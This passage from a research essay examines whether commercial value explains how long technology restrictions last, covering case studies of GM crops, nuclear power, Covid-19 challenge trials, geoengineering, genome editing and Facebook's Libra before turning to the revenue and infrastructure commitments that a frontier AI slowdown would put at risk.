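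Value still matters in this example because it determines the chance of repeal. The ban has about a 51 percent chance of lasting ten years, but it would have had only a 4 percent chance if the banned technology's potential had grown as fast as its rival's. So commercial value can make a restriction more likely to be repealed, even if the risk of repeal falls once the restriction has survived its first few years.

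The example leaves out a third possibility, that public hostility both reduces sales and keeps a ban in place. A restricted technology would then have few customers even if the restriction had no effect on its value.

### Were the bans on GM crops arbitrary?

In *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops*, Hansen and Wingender (2022) find that, apart from worries about exports, economics explains little of why some countries approved GM crops and others banned them. The decisions were not random, but they report that the two groups of countries looked similar beforehand in growing conditions, farm productivity and income per person.

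Timing seems to have mattered more. Bolivia and Colombia allowed companies to run field trials while officials assessed the risks, so both countries authorized GM crops before the opposition movement spread from Europe. Peru required the trials and the risk assessment to happen one after the other, and opponents had organized by the time a company could have sold seed there. Europe's approval process was also slow, and it coincided with the BSE crisis.

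Researchers have four main ways to find out how much of a technology's low value is due to a restriction. They can look at forecasts made before the restriction, earnings where the technology is legal, share prices when a government announces a rule, and sales after repeal.

### What companies expected beforehand

A forecast made before anyone expects a restriction can't reflect the damage the restriction does. For GM crops, field trials are a better guide than published forecasts, because companies had to spend money on them. Companies must test a GM crop outdoors before applying to sell it, and developing one takes 8 to 12 years. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) counted 1,687 notifications of such trials in the EU between 1991 and 2001. Maize, oilseed rape, sugar beet and potatoes accounted for three-quarters of them. Large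 companies concentrated on crops that cover a lot of European farmland, so they evidently expected to sell seed there.

Judging by the trials, Europe would probably have had few GM foods with an obvious benefit to consumers even if governments had kept approving new products. The traits most likely to appeal to shoppers were changes to the harvested product, such as its nutrients or how it ripened, but these made up only 18 percent of the traits that companies and universities tested. Trials of many such traits were already becoming rarer after 1995, in the United States as well as Europe, and Lheureux and Menrad suggest technical difficulties and high production costs as reasons.

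Early expectations can be much too high, as the forecasts for supersonic airliners were, or too low if companies suspect a restriction is coming.

### What farmers earn elsewhere

GM crops are legal in much of the Americas and parts of Asia, so economists can measure what farmers there gain from them. The best-known summary, *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014), combined 147 studies of GM soybeans, maize and cotton. On average, the crops raised yields by 22 percent, reduced the quantity of pesticide by 37 percent and raised farmers' profits by 68 percent. The profit figure is after costs such as spraying and seed, including the higher price of GM seed.

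A European farmer should expect a much smaller gain in profit, because the gains were about 60 percentage points higher in developing countries than in rich ones. Most of the data also concern insect-resistant crops, which raised yields by 25 percent. Herbicide-tolerant crops, which survive being sprayed with weedkiller, raised yields by only 9 percent. Their estimated effect on profit was a gain of 64 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 25 percent to a gain of 153 percent.

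Many of the original studies did not report how much their results varied, so Klümper and Qaim could not give the more precise ones extra weight. Journal articles reported yield gains 12 percentage points higher than other publications did. Klümper and Qaim doubt that this gap reflects a preference among journals for impressive results, because some journal articles reported losses and some of the reports from outside academia were of poor quality. They found no significant sign that industry funding had inflated the estimates.

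Another problem is that farms that choose GM seed may differ from farms that don't. Hansen and Wingender therefore compared whole countries, using data on 60 crops in 120 countries before and after governments approved GM varieties. Yields rose a great deal in poor, warm countries, where pests do the most damage. In countries with a climate and income like those of the United States, only cotton yields rose. American farmers still plant GM maize and soybeans because these varieties make weeds and pests cheaper to control. Hansen and Wingender estimate that GM crops added $39 billion to world farm output in 2019 and that bans prevented another $69 billion. The bans hurt sub-Saharan Africa most.

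More recent figures cover some crops that matter in Europe. Brookes (2026), in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, estimates that GM crops have raised farmers' incomes by $384.9 billion since 1996, or $106 per hectare. American and Canadian growers of herbicide-tolerant sugar beet gained an average of $146 per hectare, nearly all of it from cheaper weed control. Herbicide-tolerant maize brought American farmers only about $33 per hectare. Romanian farmers gained about $45 per hectare from GM soybeans between 1999 and 2006, before Romania's entry into the EU forced them to stop growing them.

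Brookes works for a consultancy, PG Economics, and has to fill gaps in the data by extending old studies to later years, which he acknowledges could make his estimates too high or too low. Early gains can also fade. *Public Concerns, Farm-Level Performance, and the GM Crop Debate* (Barbosa, Zurita and colleagues, 2026) reports that some benefits in American maize and soybeans shrank as weeds became resistant to the herbicide.

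Foreign earnings are an imperfect guide to what GM crops would earn in Europe, because pests do less damage to maize in most of Europe and keeping GM and conventional crops apart is expensive for farmers there. But foreign earnings may also be too low a benchmark, because European rules affect farmers elsewhere. Mexico approved GM soybeans in 2012, then withdrew permission after honey producers worried about their exports to the EU. Fear of losing export markets also kept a herbicide-tolerant wheat from going on sale.

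### How share prices reacted

If investors think a new rule will reduce a company's profits, its share price should fall when they learn of the rule. Researchers estimate how the price would have moved with the rest of the market and attribute any difference to the news. *Regulatory Events and Biotech Firm Share Prices* (Dohlman, Hall and Somwaru, 2002) applied this method to agricultural biotechnology companies, whose shares had done badly since 1998. Prices fell when governments banned or delayed GM crops. Prices moved less when food companies restricted their use of the crops, which suggests that investors worried more about regulation than about food companies' reluctance to buy.

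A later test was less clear. Germany banned Monsanto's MON810 maize in April 2009. Finger (2010), in *Stock price responses on the German suspension of genetically modified maize*, found no significant change in the share prices of Monsanto, Bayer or BASF on the day of the ban. In the weeks around the German minister's first public mention of a possible ban that February, Monsanto's shares did about 13 percent worse than expected from the overall market and BASF's about 17 percent worse, though both results were only weakly significant.

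Finger suggests that investors had already allowed for the ban by April. This is a general problem with the method, since an expected rule may cause no reaction when it arrives. The size of the February falls is also hard to believe, because German farmers had planted only 3,180 hectares of the maize, and BASF was mainly a chemical company and did not own the trait. The financial crisis meant that many other things were moving share prices in February 2009.

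Beigi and Budzinski (2013), in *Reservations on the Use of Event Studies to Evaluate Economic Policy*, accept that event studies can show what moves share prices but warn against using them to judge policies. Traders may plan to sell long before a policy takes full effect, and their reactions show nothing about unlisted companies or farmers.

### What happens when a ban ends

Sales soon after repeal are the most direct test of whether a ban was holding back a valuable product. Hansen and Wingender found that GM varieties covered about 80 percent of a crop's area ten years after the first legal harvest, and just over 90 percent after 20 years in the countries that began earliest. Farmers paid extra for the seed, so they must have thought it worthwhile.

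However, governments are probably more likely to approve a crop where farmers want it most, so adoption might be lower if the remaining countries lifted their bans. Poor sales after a long ban also wouldn't prove that the product had always been worthless, because companies might need years to rebuild their research and find customers.

Europe has not yet run this test. Once the new law on gene-edited plants applies in 2028, sales will show whether farmers and shoppers want some of those products, but not what Europe lost by rejecting the older GM crops, which stay under the old rules.

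### Where the research went

European field trials show how quickly a restriction can reduce investment. The European Commission (2008) counted 264 trial notifications in 1997, the most in any year, and 56 in 2002. Lheureux and Menrad, who counted only plant trials, found that they fell 76 percent between 1998 and 2001 and attributed this mainly to the halt.

The halt stopped companies from getting approval to sell new crops but did not prohibit field trials. Many companies apparently saw no point in testing what they could not sell. Trials in the United States were increasing at the time, so the technology had not disappointed developers everywhere. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because American developers filed a notification every year while a European notification covered 2.6 years on average. But Lheureux and Menrad concluded that this could not account for the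 difference in trend.

The law was only one reason for the decline. Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* describes an EU survey in which 61 percent of private-sector respondents had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years. About 22 percent of all respondents gave legal uncertainty as their main reason, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*.

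The number of trials partly recovered after 2002, passing 100 in 2009, and then fell again. WATTAgNet's *EU researching fewer new genetically modified plants* (2012) reports 41 applications in the first five months of 2012, only 10 of them for plants with new or improved traits. Activists also destroyed researchers' crops, according to Farmers Weekly's *Number of GM field trials in Europe in decline*. Vandalism raises the cost of research, but it is neither a government restriction nor evidence that farmers don't want the seed.

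Syngenta, a Swiss company, was one of two large companies that moved research to the United States. In 2004 it ended its GM crop research at Jealott's Hill in England, cutting about 130 jobs, and moved the work to North Carolina. About two-thirds of its biotechnology research was already there, according to Chemistry World's *Syngenta plans to transfer GM research to the US*. A spokesman said the company had to develop crops in the countries where it would sell them. Syngenta was giving up on GM crops in Britain but still planned to invest in British science. Times Higher Education's *Last biotech moves GM research to US* reported that it would spend £10 million on a new biology complex at Jealott's Hill.

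BASF followed in January 2012, moving the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina. It expected to cut 140 jobs in Europe. Board member Stefan Marcinowski blamed a lack of acceptance among "the majority of consumers, farmers and politicians", according to Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe*. The company stopped developing crops meant only for European fields but kept research centers in Ghent and Berlin, according to Potato Business' *BASF to concentrate plant biotechnology activities on main markets in America*. A year later, BASF (2013) also stopped seeking European approval for three GM potatoes. It cited regulatory uncertainty and threats to destroy its fields, and did not mention consumers.

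Critics doubted that regulation was the real problem. Greenpeace (2012) pointed out that BASF already had permission to grow another potato, Amflora, and called it a "commercial flop". Amflora produced starch for industry, so shoppers' dislike of GM food can't fully explain its failure. But BASF had waited more than 13 years for approval, which gave competitors plenty of time to develop alternatives.

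A similar dispute concerns whether falling sales made British supermarkets drop their GM tomato purée. David Lawrence, Syngenta's head of research, later wrote that sales were still rising at the height of the controversy and that the product disappeared because the EU had not approved the tomatoes for growing. Syngenta had an interest in blaming the regulators, and his account does not explain why the shops could not have kept selling imported purée.

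### How much of the low value did Europe's restrictions cause?

For animal feed, the restrictions are probably the main reason GM maize earns European farmers so little. The EU grows roughly 10 million hectares of maize. If herbicide-tolerant varieties covered 80 percent of that area and earned farmers the American average of $33 per hectare, the gain would be about $260 million a year. Spain's 70,000 or so hectares of MON810, an insect-resistant maize, would bring in less than $20 million even at $278 per hectare, the highest national average Brookes reports for that trait. On these rough figures, European farmers get less than a tenth of what GM maize could be worth to them. They should have little difficulty finding buyers, since livestock farmers already use imported GM feed.

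The restrictions probably mattered much less for food, since shops and manufacturers avoided GM ingredients they could legally have sold. Public hostility would have kept many of these products off the shelves even without the approval halt, although labeling rules made the products easier to avoid.

The money that companies lost in Europe was also modest. Brookes estimates that farmers in rich countries gained $3.47 for every extra dollar they spent on GM seed. At that rate, $260 million in gains for maize farmers would bring seed companies about $75 million a year, less than a thousandth of BASF's sales in 2011. Sugar beet and other crops would add to this, but the companies still had more to gain by selling to farmers in the Americas than by fighting European governments. So the commercial explanation still partly holds for GM crops, even though Europe's restrictions created much of the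 commercial weakness it relies on.

Europe's rules did not stop seed companies from improving GM crops in the Americas, but the overland ban may have prevented improvements to supersonic airliners everywhere. Reverse causation may therefore matter more for supersonic flight, but it is also harder to measure because there are no foreign earnings to compare. It explains little about cultivated meat, whose funding collapsed before the first state ban.

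## Valuable technologies whose restrictions held

GM crops would have earned seed companies little in Europe, so the commercial explanation accounts fairly easily for the long restrictions on them. It is harder to apply to nuclear power, Covid-19 challenge trials, solar geoengineering, heritable human genome editing and Facebook's Libra currency, which all had supporters who expected very large benefits. But for some of these technologies, the public would have received most of the benefit, and the companies or governments that had to act could expect only a small share.

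### Nuclear power

Some countries banned nuclear power. Austria finished a plant at Zwentendorf, then narrowly voted in 1978 not to switch it on. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed its four plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 said abandoning nuclear power had cost the country more than €50 billion and planned new reactors, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Germany responded to Fukushima by closing its plants, which had supplied about a fifth of its electricity. The last of them shut in April 2023.

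The United States never banned nuclear power, but new plants became too expensive to build. According to Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much and took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s. Only two reactors begun after 1978 had been completed or were starting up by 2023, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

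Heninger estimated what the United States was giving up by the way it regulated nuclear power. He assumed that under better regulation, nuclear electricity could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than electricity from coal. Switching a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear would then directly save $16 billion a year. It would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution and $30 billion in climate damage, but power companies can't charge for those benefits. He found almost no direct saving if nuclear power replaced natural gas, which has become the largest source of American electricity.

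Researchers disagree about how much of the rise in nuclear construction costs was due to regulation. Heninger blames increasingly strict safety rules, especially those that changed during construction. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* also blames regulation. It says that, contrary to expectation, progressives who support nuclear power argue that regulation added little to its cost, while those who oppose it argue that regulation added a lot.

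*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) uses five decades of American data and finds several causes of rising construction costs. Safety rules accounted for some of the increase, but more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Plants built to an existing design cost more than the first plant of that design, according to MIT's article on the research, *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns*.

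This finding complicates the earlier suggestion that nuclear plants became expensive partly because builders lost practice. AI Impacts' Rick Korzekwa points out that until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity reduced the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. Costs then began to rise, more slowly in France than in the United States. If practice had been making construction cheaper, repeat plants should have cost less than the first ones. Changing rules or poor management could have cancelled out the savings. Costs in South Korea did not rise, so the increase was not inherent in the technology.

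Power companies could have collected some of the money at stake, but they had less reason to fight the restrictions than the totals suggest. State regulators set the prices of many American utilities to cover their costs plus a return on their investment, so much of the saving from a cheaper plant would go to customers. Most utilities could also sell electricity from coal or gas.

German utilities had much more to lose because their plants were already running. According to an estimate cited by Heninger, closing half of them raised the yearly cost of producing electricity by $1.6 billion. The companies won an extension of the plants' operating lives in 2010, lost it the next year and went to court. In 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation, but the plants still closed.

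Several of these restrictions are now weakening. On September 23, 2026, Italy's Senate approved a legal framework for new reactors by 81 votes to 51, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). The law does not authorize any reactors, and the small reactors the government prefers would cost €3 billion to €6 billion for 300 megawatts. An adviser at the climate think tank ECCO expects the law to reveal "the limited interest of private investors". If the adviser is right, the ban was preventing little profit by the time it ended.

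Utilities are more visible in Switzerland, which has banned new nuclear plants since 2018. Parliament has voted to lift the ban, and the power companies Axpo, Alpiq and BKW are campaigning for repeal, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026). Opponents say they have collected more than 131,800 signatures, and 50,000 are enough to force a referendum, which could take place as early as February 2027. In the United States, a presidential order of May 2025 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reform its rules. Guerra and Khlaaf object that officials are using a supposed AI arms race to justify looser nuclear regulation.

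### Challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait for some of them to catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they deliberately infect far fewer volunteers to get results sooner. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. In the United States, these trials need approval from institutional review boards, which judge whether medical research is ethical. Congress established this review system in 1974 after several scandals, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

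In *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (2020), Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed testing Covid-19 vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, and 38,000 people offered to take part. But researchers did not infect the first volunteers until early 2021, in London, after regulators had authorized several vaccines.

AI Impacts used an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion over 25 months. At that rate, ending it two months sooner would have saved $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion. *Testing fractional doses of COVID-19 vaccines* (Więcek, Ahuja et al., 2022) put the worldwide value of vaccinating people one month sooner at $500 billion or more.

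It is much less certain that challenge trials would have saved those months. AI Impacts assumed that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, although it also reports that preparation takes at least eight months. Eight months from March 2020 was November, when Pfizer and Moderna announced the results of their ordinary trials. *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* (Berry, Berry and colleagues, 2020) simulated 756 combinations of assumptions. With only 30 days of preparation, a challenge trial could bring approval one month sooner than the best alternative and prevent about 8,000 American deaths. With slower preparation, an ordinary trial with regular checks of the results usually did better.

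Even if a challenge trial had saved time, the company that ran it would have collected little of the value. Więcek and colleagues estimate that a course of vaccine was worth $500 to $1,000 to society, while manufacturers charged $6 to $40, at most 8 percent of that value.

Heninger thinks that Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions of dollars in extra profit by finishing their vaccine trials two months sooner. Korzekwa doubts it, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. Governments had ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance, so a faster trial would mostly have brought the same payments forward. At a discount rate of 10 percent, receiving $10 billion two months early is worth only about $160 million. A company could have gained more by reaching the market before its rivals, but a volunteer's death could have damaged its reputation.

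The companies' behavior supports Korzekwa's view. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck 2022) reports that Pfizer and Moderna told Congress in July 2020 that they did not intend to run challenge trials. Johnson & Johnson, whose vaccine was less far along, paid a laboratory to prepare the virus because it feared too few people would be catching Covid-19 by the time its ordinary trial began. Infections rose instead, and the company dropped the idea. Ethical rules have kept challenge trials rare for decades, but no company tried very hard to overcome them here.

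### Solar geoengineering

The most widely discussed form of solar geoengineering would use aircraft to spread tiny particles in the stratosphere, where they would reflect some sunlight back into space. AI Impacts estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. It could also shift rainfall, damage the ozone layer and commit the world to continuing it for a long time.

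Nobody could charge the world for a cooler climate, so the gains look much smaller to anyone who might pay for the project. AI Impacts estimates the net benefit to a large country at around $10 billion a year. A coastal city could build flood defenses for the same price or less. An oil company might gain by protecting its market from climate policy, but the benefit would hardly exceed the cost, and customers and governments might punish the company.

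No worldwide law prohibits geoengineering. Until 2006 scientists published only one or two papers a year on it, because most considered the subject taboo. That year Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued for research, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Outdoor experiments remained difficult. In 2012 a British team cancelled a plan to spray water from a balloon after disputes about a patent and the lack of rules for such research. Harvard researchers planned a 2021 flight over northern Sweden to test equipment without releasing particles. They called it off after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people there, and ended the project in 2024.

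Only a handful of small outdoor geoengineering experiments had taken place by December 2024, according to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024). Katharine Ricke, a climate scientist, told the magazine that people worry about what such experiments would lead to. Scientists quoted by CleanTechnica (2026) warn against releasing substances into the atmosphere with "no governance framework".

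Solar geoengineering is a weaker counterexample than its estimated value in the trillions makes it seem, partly because its benefits are mostly in the future. The particles would cool the planet within months or years, so a government loses little by waiting. The estimate also depends on how harmful climate change will be. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that climate change has had only marginal effects on human societies so far, and questions whether even research is wise. Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has deployed the technology, but he thinks the delay in research needs another explanation.

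Some investors now expect to profit from geoengineering. Stardust, an Israeli-American company developing reflective particles, raised $60 million in 2025 and hopes to sell its technology to governments. Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering, so companies may face more formal restrictions just as they begin to have money at stake.

### Heritable human genome editing

Doctors can already treat some diseases by editing genes in a patient's blood cells, and the patient's children don't inherit those changes. If scientists edit an embryo, the resulting child may pass the change on to later generations.

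In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him because the procedure was unsafe and the girls did not need it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. By 2020 at least 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, some with exceptions, and none explicitly allowed it. Since the end of 2015, the US Congress has used its yearly spending laws to stop the FDA from considering applications for such work. A House subcommittee tried to drop that provision in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

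Clinics could charge parents directly, so companies could probably capture much of the value. If the parents of 1 percent of the roughly 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year paid $50,000 each, sales would be about $1.8 billion a year. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many parents would want the procedure or whether it can be made safe. Most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can already have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A larger market would depend on making many edits at once, which scientists can't yet do reliably, to reduce the risk of common diseases or change traits such as height.

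For years hardly any company had a stake in ending the restriction on embryo editing. That changed in 2025, when Manhattan Genomics started work on it and another American company, Preventive, announced it had raised $30 million. Preventive's backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Manhattan Genomics and Preventive both say they will study safety first. But a trade association for companies that develop gene therapies joined scientific societies that year in calling for a ten-year moratorium. A scandal over edited babies could turn the public against its members' products too. The restriction has lasted more than a decade, but well-funded companies have only just begun to test it.

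### Facebook's Libra

In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency that people could send to each other through its apps. A reserve of ordinary currencies and government bonds would keep its value stable. Facebook had about 2.4 billion monthly users, and its 27 partners included Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. Each was expected to invest at least $10 million.

Facebook could hope to keep much of the value of its planned currency. In March 2019, before Facebook announced the currency, an analyst at the bank Barclays forecast that it could bring the company between $3 billion and $19 billion a year in new revenue by 2021. The forecast may have been far too optimistic, but it was made before regulators reacted, which a fair test requires.

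Governments reacted quickly, worried about money laundering, privacy and losing control over their own currencies. In September the French finance minister said he would not allow Libra in Europe. In October two US senators warned Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Stripe that regulators would look closely at all their payment businesses if they stayed in the project. All three left within days, as did eBay; PayPal had already left. These companies were easier to deter because regulators could disrupt their existing, profitable businesses.

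The remaining partners gave up the plan for a currency based on several others, renamed the project Diem and moved it from Switzerland to the United States, but they still couldn't win approval. In January 2022 they sold Diem's technology to a California bank, Silvergate, for about $182 million. Diem's chief executive said talks with federal regulators had made clear that the project could not go ahead.

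Regulators stopped Facebook's Libra, but other companies' stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, grew from a few billion dollars in 2019 to more than $300 billion by late 2025. In July 2025 a new US law gave stablecoins a legal framework, though it prevents large non-financial companies such as Facebook's owner, Meta, from issuing them unless a committee of senior officials unanimously agrees. Libra is therefore good evidence that governments can stop a rich company, but not that they can hold back a valuable technology for long.

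### Regulators who get blame but no credit

Korzekwa concluded from the studies of nuclear power, challenge trials and geoengineering that social attitudes strongly influence whether anyone pursues a technology. A company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics would risk a fine, and doctors and regulators might also refuse to work with it again. He also thinks scientists have unusual influence early on, when the public and politicians rely on them to say what is acceptable. Heninger argues in AI Impacts' essay on muddling along that preventing innovation is much easier than stopping a technology from spreading once it exists.

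Korzekwa also points to regulators' incentives. People blame them for approving something that causes harm but give them little credit for approving something that works well. A refusal, as Seidman noted of new drugs, has few visible victims. Review boards are an extreme case because researchers can't appeal their decisions, and when a study succeeds, the researchers and their university get the prestige.

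Suppose a new product has a 99 percent chance of bringing society $1 billion in benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected benefit is $990 million and the expected harm is $100 million, so approving it would benefit society on average. But an official who would be fired after an accident and gain nothing from a success would be better off refusing, even if the benefit were ten times as large. In the earlier lobbying model, the chance of repeal would stay close to zero no matter how much the product was worth.

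Political pressure may also have affected Libra. David Marcus, who led the project at Facebook, later wrote that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had told the chair of the Federal Reserve that approving it would be political suicide. Marcus was not at the meeting and had an obvious interest in blaming politics.

But officials don't always prefer to refuse. AIDS patients drew attention to the FDA's delays, and the agency began approving drugs faster. During the pandemic, the US government spent more than $18 billion to speed up vaccines, and its leaders wanted credit for the result. Officials' fear of blame also can't explain why Italy and Austria rejected nuclear power, since voters made those decisions themselves.

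### Does capturable value rescue the claim?

Korzekwa was unsure who could have collected the value in AI Impacts' cases. A defender of the commercial explanation could argue that restrictions last only when no one could collect much value from the technology, however valuable it is to society. The five cases give this stronger claim mixed support.

| Case | What could its backers have collected? | How long has the restriction held? | Does low capturable value explain it? |
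|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year, shared with customers | Decades in several countries | Partly |
| Covid-19 challenge trials | Little beyond earlier payment | Decades for challenge trials in general | Mostly |
| Solar geoengineering | Around $10 billion a year for a large country, little for a firm | Since at least 2006 for most outdoor research | Mostly |
| Heritable genome editing | Unknown | Since 2015 in the United States | Unclear |
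| Libra | $3 billion to $19 billion a year in revenue, on one forecast | About three years | No |

This defense is fair for challenge trials and geoengineering. Even without knowing that the restrictions held, anyone could have predicted that vaccine makers would charge much less than a vaccine was worth to society, and that nobody could make the world pay for a cooler climate.

An appeal to capturable value stops being fair if the defender counts the restriction itself as a reason the value could not be captured. Facebook collected nothing from Libra because regulators stopped it, but that can't also explain why the regulators succeeded. Capturable value has to mean what a company could collect if the product were legal. The defender must also say in advance how much money is enough. Otherwise, anyone can dismiss a $19 billion forecast as too small or too speculative after the project has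 failed.

By that standard, Libra shows that governments can stop a project with substantial capturable value. It does not show that such restrictions last, because the block on Facebook's currency held for only a few years before the project ended, and rival products flourished.

Nuclear power meets the duration requirement. German utilities owned working plants, knew what they were worth, lobbied and sued, and still lost them. A defender can correctly reply that these companies could sell other electricity and received compensation, and that this could have been known beforehand. That reply narrows the claim to one that restrictions fail when the companies affected stand to lose a great deal that they can't replace or recover. None of the five cases clearly combines a loss of that kind with a restriction that held for decades, so they neither confirm nor refute the narrower claim.

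## How much money depends on frontier AI, and who would lose from a slowdown

A slowdown of frontier AI would put far more money at risk than the restrictions on nuclear power, GM crops or Libra did, but nobody is earning most of that money yet. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Five technology companies plan to spend up to $828 billion this year on infrastructure. If governments stopped companies from training better models, they could still earn revenue from existing ones. But the infrastructure will pay off only if sales keep growing fast, so its owners and their lenders have the most to lose.

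### Revenue

*Run-rate revenue* is recent revenue scaled up to a yearly figure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put its run-rate revenue at about $81 billion on October 31, 2026. It calculates this from 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic has never earned that much in a year. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, including $17 billion from July to September.

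Reports of OpenAI's revenue differ. Writing in *Scoop* in late September, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who put the company's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion, or about $5.8 billion a month. But OpenAI told investors that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter, an average of $3.3 billion a month, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. TechnoEdge's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) gives an annual run rate of about $50 billion, which fits the quarterly revenue much better. The higher figure may include contracts that customers had signed but not yet started paying for.

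OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and its quarterly results were nearly 20 percent below its own projections.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an article in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, gives the longest series of figures for the two companies' combined run rate. The run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The latest figures add up to about $131 billion, a rise of 25 percent in roughly three months. At that pace, revenue would multiply by about 2.4 in a year. Very few companies of any size grow that fast, but growth has clearly slowed since earlier in 2026, without any restriction.

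### Commitments and capital spending

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and the infrastructure that supports it. Some contracts are *take-or-pay*, meaning Anthropic owes a minimum payment even if it uses less capacity. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

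If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its October rate, it would cover the first year of these payments and leave about $10 billion for salaries and all other costs. The payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, so revenue would have to grow by almost half just to pay for computing.

Anthropic also has a lot of cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post about the documents for the company's initial public offering (IPO), reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. The IPO in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If revenue stopped growing now, the shortfall on computing payments up to 2030 would be about $120 billion, which is less than the company's cash. A slowdown could therefore end Anthropic's growth without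 soon making it default, though its other costs would use up some of the remaining cash.

OpenAI is more exposed. TechnoEdge reports that its operating loss in the third quarter was about $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, so it needs investors to keep funding it. Anthropic's operating loss was much smaller, at $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes that loss to computing capacity rented on short terms. Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before.

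The companies that build data centers account for the largest sums. Five technology companies could spend as much as $828 billion in 2026 on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment (*capital spending*), according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In late October, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. That total includes leases that run for up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

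These totals overlap, so adding $900.9 billion to $3 trillion would count some data centers twice. When Anthropic rents capacity from Google, for example, the same chips may appear in both Google's capital spending and Anthropic's commitments.

### Income from existing models and bets on growth

You and Bye think that if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while, because many businesses have not yet adopted existing models. They also argue that if combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and progress then stops, AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. If they are right, a ban on training more capable models, unlike an order to withdraw existing ones, would leave most of the companies' current income intact, at least at first.

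But the builders are counting on future income. The $828 billion that five companies may spend this year is more than six times the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the five companies also use data centers for their own products and for ordinary cloud computing. But You and Bye cite an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, and this year's capital spending would be about four times that.

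Sales could grow enough to justify the spending if more customers adopt models much like today's, or if better models can do work that today's can't. You and Bye suggest that the acceleration in early 2026 came from coding agents (AI systems that write software largely unaided) becoming good enough to use widely. A halt in training would leave many data centers underused if most future growth needs another such step, but few if adoption alone can fill them. Nobody can yet separate the effect of wider adoption from that of better models, because models have improved throughout the period for which there are revenue figures.

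According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its models do more and more of the work of developing their successors. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Such a company has less reason to fight a rule that also binds all its competitors than one that binds it alone.

### AI's share of American growth

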